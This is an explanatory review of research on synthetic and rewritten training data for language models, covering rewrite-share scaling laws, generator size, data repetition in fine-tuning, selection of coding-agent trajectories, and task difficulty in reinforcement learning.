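For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural training text was unfiltered Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model produced three kinds of synthetic text: pages rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like English, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters based on keywords from the crawl. They measured loss on many kinds of English text, excluding code and mathematics.

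Rewritten pages alone were no better than the crawl, and textbook chapters alone were clearly worse. But with a large training budget, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds crawl reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than the crawl alone. In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of rewritten pages settled near 30%. This figure is approximate because the search included 20% and 50% but nothing in between. Textbook chapters worked best at under 5% for small models and budgets, and at somewhat more for larger ones.

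The crawl was unfiltered, so rewriting also made some of the improvements that filtering would have made, and the speedup over well-filtered text would probably be smaller. Kang and colleagues also didn't count the compute needed to generate the rewritten text.

In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) count the operations used to rewrite data as well as those used to train on it. Training on a token takes the usual 6 × N operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model being trained. Each rewritten token adds about 2 × M operations to read the original and another 2 × M to write the new version, where M is the number of parameters in the rewriter. A rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters therefore uses about 6.8 billion operations per rewritten token. This is more than twice the compute needed to train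 a 500-million-parameter model on that token, but only about 5% of the compute needed for a 22-billion-parameter model.

When natural text is plentiful, their scaling law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R)

R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites. The first two terms come from the Chinchilla law, and the irreducible loss now depends on the share:

E(R) = E₀ − λ₁ × log(1 − (1 − ρ₁)R) − λ₂ × log(ρ₂ + (1 − ρ₂)R)

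The λ's, ρ's and E₀ are fitted constants. The first logarithm adds a penalty that grows as the mixture contains less natural text, and the second adds one that grows as it contains fewer rewrites. The best share balances these penalties. Neither depends on model size, so in this law the best share can change with scale only because rewriting takes relatively less compute.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOPs on FineWeb-Edu and rewrites of it. For loss on a varied set of texts, the best share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs to 32% at 10^22, where it levels off. They then trained four 22-billion-parameter models at about 10^22 FLOPs, with shares of 0%, 32%, 50% and 100%. The model with 32% did best, and its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction. This tests extrapolation well because the models used 33 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

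The best share of rewrites depends heavily on the test. When the test was loss on correct answers to mathematics and code problems, the fitted best share reached 100% within the range of the small runs. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) judged mixtures by the average score on 12 benchmarks instead of loss on general text, and found a best share between 60% and 80%. Rewriting text into tables improved answers to questions about a passage but lowered scores on HellaSwag, which tests finishing a passage. A developer who measures loss on ordinary prose will therefore choose far fewer rewrites than one who measures performance on exam questions.

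Much of the gain at 10^22 FLOPs was on kinds of text that FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks. Loss in bits per byte fell from 1.106 to 0.694 on computer code, which accounts for a third of the average improvement over 16 sources. On C4 it hardly changed, from 0.827 to 0.828. The rewriter was trained on a lot of code and mathematics, and some of that knowledge probably reached the new model through the rewrites. The value of a rewritten page therefore depends on both the page and the rewriter, and the constants in E(R) are specific to one rewriter, one set of instructions and one source of natural text. When Roberts and colleagues started from the web data in *DataComp-LM* instead, rewriting still helped, but less.

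### Does a larger generator write better training text?

Using a larger model to rewrite training pages apparently doesn't produce better training data beyond a modest model size. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model's text was better than the 3-billion-parameter model's, but the 70-billion-parameter model's text was no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's, and it was worse when the pages were rewritten in a Wikipedia-like style. They tested the text by training a 1-billion-parameter model on only 5 billion tokens, of which at most 20% were synthetic.

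Niklaus and colleagues found an even lower threshold. They used Gemma 3 models of five sizes to turn web pages into mathematics problems with solutions, then trained models on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Generator's parameters | Score, 1.2-billion-parameter model | Score, 6.2-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 14.39 |
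| 1 billion | 15.31 | 16.85 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 16.69 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 17.06 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 16.69 |

Scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 between runs with different random seeds, so most of the differences between generators above 1 billion parameters could be chance. One complicated instruction, which asked the generator to plan before rewriting, did work better with a 4-billion-parameter model.

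The instruction given to the generator and the variety of its output mattered more than the generator's size. Among generators with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, SmolLM2 gave the best results, although only 68% of its sampled mathematics problems had complete solutions. All of Qwen 3's sampled problems had complete solutions, but 115 of the 1,000 began with identical text. A rater who judged each problem separately would miss this repetition and probably prefer Qwen 3's problems.

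Rewriting also weakens the link between a page's quality score and its value as training data. Models that Niklaus and colleagues trained only on FineWeb pages with high educational scores averaged 11.82, and those trained only on low-scoring pages averaged 8.83. When they rewrote the low-scoring pages as tutorials and mixed them half and half with high-scoring originals, the average was 12.99. Using rewritten high-scoring pages instead gave 14.30. The original page's quality still matters, but a developer who had thrown away the low-scoring pages would have lost useful material.

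Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that Wikipedia-style rewriting raises quality scores, but they left open whether it also improves the text for training. In the study, mixing high-scoring pages with Wikipedia-style versions of such pages raised the benchmark average from 11.82 to 13.14. So this kind of rewriting can make better training text, at least for these benchmarks, even if it adds no facts.

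### Can more rewriting replace more original text?

Synthetic data can replace some original text, but the gain from each extra rewritten version shrinks. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with 200 million tokens of web text and a 300-million-parameter model. With the best number of epochs and strong weight decay, the original text alone gave a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rewritten versions of every document lowered the loss to 3.41, the same improvement that 1.48 times as much original text would give. At 32 versions, the loss had nearly stopped improving.

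The rewritten versions contain about 3.7 billion tokens (164,000 documents × 32 versions × 708 tokens) and had the same effect as 96 million new tokens, so it took about 39 synthetic tokens to replace each new one.

Joining all the versions of a document into one long document, with the original last, raised the gain from 1.48 to 1.64 times the data. Splitting each original into pieces and inserting generated explanations of how one piece leads to the next gave 1.80, with less sign of leveling off. But the generator was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on far more text, so some of the gain may come from what it learned from that text.

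Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, put the limit in a formula. They replace D in the Chinchilla law with D + η × D′, where D is the number of original tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is what one of those is worth relative to a new token. As D′ grows, η × D′ approaches a ceiling of R* × D, with

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

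The exponents ρ and σ are negative, so extra versions add less when the model is larger or has more original text per parameter. The published constants give the following ceilings at 20 original tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Ceiling for repetition | Ceiling for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 × D | 35 × D |
| 100 million | 8 × D | 7 × D |
| 600 million | 4 × D | 0.7 × D |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 × D | 0.03 × D |

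If the last row is right, paraphrasing is almost useless for large models. But the fit used models with at most 600 million parameters, and the results of Roberts and colleagues cast doubt on extending it to larger ones. Their 22-billion-parameter model averaged 0.983 bits per byte with 32% rewrites and 1.061 without any. The two studies measured different things, though: Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis tested on text like their original data, while the gains Roberts and colleagues found at 22 billion parameters were small on ordinary web prose and large on code.

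A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues is a fairer test of replacement, because the rewriter was trained on little besides the original text. They limited that text to 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. For each model size, they trained a rewriter of the same size on those tokens once, then used 1,000 examples from a stronger model to teach it to follow rewriting instructions. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, models trained on a mix of original text and rewrites reached a lower loss than models trained only on repeated original text. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the training budget grew from the equivalent of 3 epochs to 24. On general-knowledge questions, however, training on the original text alone gave better results up to 6 epochs.

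This contradicts the earlier formula more directly. For a 3-billion-parameter model with 5 billion original tokens, that formula's constants give repetition the higher ceiling, 5.9 × D compared with 3.9 × D.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report larger gains from a rewriter that adapts to the model in training. Whenever the model stopped improving, they retrained the rewriter to produce text that would help the model at that point. With a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla ratio recommends, adaptive rewriting was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many new tokens as repeating the original text. At 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, it also beat training on an equal amount of new web text, though Yu and Xiong say that this comparison isn't like for like. They also measured value by benchmark accuracy and steered the rewriter with instruction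 tasks, which may favor text that resembles the benchmarks. Kim and colleagues used loss on web text and a carefully tuned baseline, which probably explains part of the difference between their 1.48 and Yu and Xiong's 5.2.

Researchers have measured the tradeoff between original and rewritten text for models of up to 3 billion parameters when original text is scarce. The 22-billion-parameter runs had plenty of original text, so they show that some rewritten text helps a large model, but not how much missing original text it could replace. None of these formulas includes the quality of the original pages or the rewrites, although the benchmark results show that both matter.

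### Do a few good examples suffice for fine-tuning?

The claim that the findings hold for fine-tuning goes back to *LIMA* (2023), in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to make a model follow instructions competitively. Later studies used automatic quality scores to choose small subsets that matched or beat the full datasets. This is probably because the model already has the knowledge and only needs to learn how to present it. If so, a few examples should be enough to teach a style of answer but not a skill the model lacks.

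Mathematics seems to need many more fine-tuning examples. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, collected about 520,000 mathematical web documents, had one large model write questions based on them, and had another write the answers. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 100,000 to 7.4 million of these examples. Increasing the number of examples from 3.2 million to 7.4 million raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 66.1% to 71.3%.

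The error rate followed a scaling law made for fine-tuning:

error = B/(D₀ + D^β) + E

D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, and D₀ represents what the model had already learned about the subject. When D^β is small compared with D₀, new examples barely change the error. An ordinary power law, which has no D₀ term, fitted the results poorly.

Qin, Dong and colleagues conclude that gains start to level off near 300 billion tokens, but their largest dataset had only 4.5 billion.

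| Synthetic tokens | Accuracy on MATH, 3 billion parameters | Accuracy on MATH, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 300 billion (predicted) | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion (predicted) | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion (predicted) | 84.4% | 83.2% |

By 1 trillion tokens, the fitted curves put the smaller model ahead of the larger one. This is hard to believe and suggests the curves aren't reliable so far beyond the data. The scaling runs also used only synthetic examples from one pair of generators, so they don't show the best proportion of synthetic data or the effect of the generator's size.

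The researchers wrote up to 150 questions for each of only 2,000 documents. Rephrasing existing questions soon stopped improving accuracy, but adding questions that combined concepts from the documents in new ways kept improving it.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest recent support for small datasets. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned models on long worked solutions and kept the number of training steps fixed, so more examples meant fewer epochs. Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on three difficult benchmarks after training on 400 examples for 128 epochs than after training on 51,200 examples for one. The limits on repetition in initial training would suggest using far fewer epochs.

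Part of the explanation is that many models often failed to finish their answers, and an attempt without a final answer scores zero. After one pass over the large set, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its attempts within the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs on a smaller set. Repetition evidently taught the model to finish its solutions, which fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly teaches form.

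The researchers also varied quality and quantity together, which is rare. They generated solutions with a weak model (0.6 billion parameters) and a stronger one (8 billion), then trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on each set. The table shows average accuracy over the three benchmarks.

| Source of the solutions | 400 examples | 1,600 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.1% | 35.5% |

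Four times as many examples helped only when the source was good, so no fixed number of weak examples is worth one strong example.

Whether the training solutions were correct made little difference to test scores. With 400 examples and 16 epochs, models trained on solutions that reached the wrong answer scored 40.0% on one mathematics test, compared with 37.3% for models trained on correct solutions. On another test, the scores were 33.3% and 34.2%. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions may come from harder problems, which could be more useful for training. If so, keeping only correct solutions would also remove many of the harder problems.

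### Fifty times the data, or better records?

Coding agents are models that work on software by running commands and editing files. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, tested whether choosing good records of such work helps. Each record contains an agent's whole attempt to fix a bug and averages about 47,000 tokens, so even 500 records contain roughly 24 million.

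Han kept the records of the 32,161 successful attempts out of 67,074 and scored them for efficiency and style. For example, an attempt scored lower on efficiency if the agent repeated similar actions after an error. Han then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 records, selected by score or at random, and measured loss on 200 held-out records with high scores and 200 typical ones.

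| Training records | High-scoring test, random selection | High-scoring test, best-scoring selection | Typical test, random selection | Typical test, best-scoring selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.4737 | 0.4704 | 0.4875 | 0.4878 |
| 1,000 | 0.4140 | 0.4106 | 0.4266 | 0.4284 |
| 2,000 | 0.3871 | 0.3732 | 0.3939 | 0.3943 |

On the high-scoring test, going from 500 to 1,000 records lowered the loss by about 0.060, while selecting for quality lowered it by about 0.003. At 2,000 records, the benefit of selection grew to 0.014, or 3.6%. Han reads this as a sign that selection matters more as the dataset grows.

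The results on typical records don't support that reading. Selection made no difference on them at 2,000 records (0.3943 against 0.3939), and it increased the loss on a third test of low-scoring records. The same score was used to choose both the training records and the high-scoring test, so the growing advantage may show only that the model was learning to predict high-scoring records. The reported significance test compares losses on individual test records, so it doesn't account for differences between repeated training runs.

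Lower loss may not mean more fixed bugs, either. Han used loss because models of this size solve only about 1% of the problems in the usual benchmark, too few to compare datasets. Quantity mattered more than this particular score between 500 and 2,000 records, but the results don't show how selection would work with tens of thousands of records, or whether a better score exists.

### What counts as good data in reinforcement learning?

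In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training makes successful behavior more likely. Each attempt can be different, so repeating a task isn't the same as repeating a text, and the developer can generate any number of tokens from one task. The number of training tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much material the developer has supplied.

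Difficulty matters in a way that it doesn't for a web page. Many methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed result in 8 attempts |
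|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

As the model improves, the same task can go from nearly useless to valuable and back to nearly useless. A developer can estimate p, the model's success rate on a task, by letting it try the task a few times, which takes much less compute than retraining. But the estimate applies only to that model at that stage of training, and it doesn't measure whether the task teaches anything that other tasks don't. Data quality also depends on the grader, because training will reinforce any wrong answers the grader accepts.

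Yu and Xiong come closest to using a measure of quality in reinforcement learning, which they use to train their rewriter. They reward it for text that is well written, faithful to the original page, and expected to help the current model. They estimate how much the text will help from how far the model's loss on it falls after training on a reference set. But these rewards measure the quality of the rewriter's output, not which pages are good tasks for training it.

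Neither this experiment nor the fine-tuning studies varied the difficulty, variety and number of reinforcement-learning tasks separately, so we can't tell from them how many ordinary tasks are worth one good one. The finding that wrong solutions to hard problems can be useful comes from fine-tuning on another model's text, and may not hold for a model that learns from its own attempts. A scaling curve based only on reinforcement-learning compute would need a new fit whenever the developer changed the tasks or the grader, just as the Chinchilla law needs one when the training data changes.
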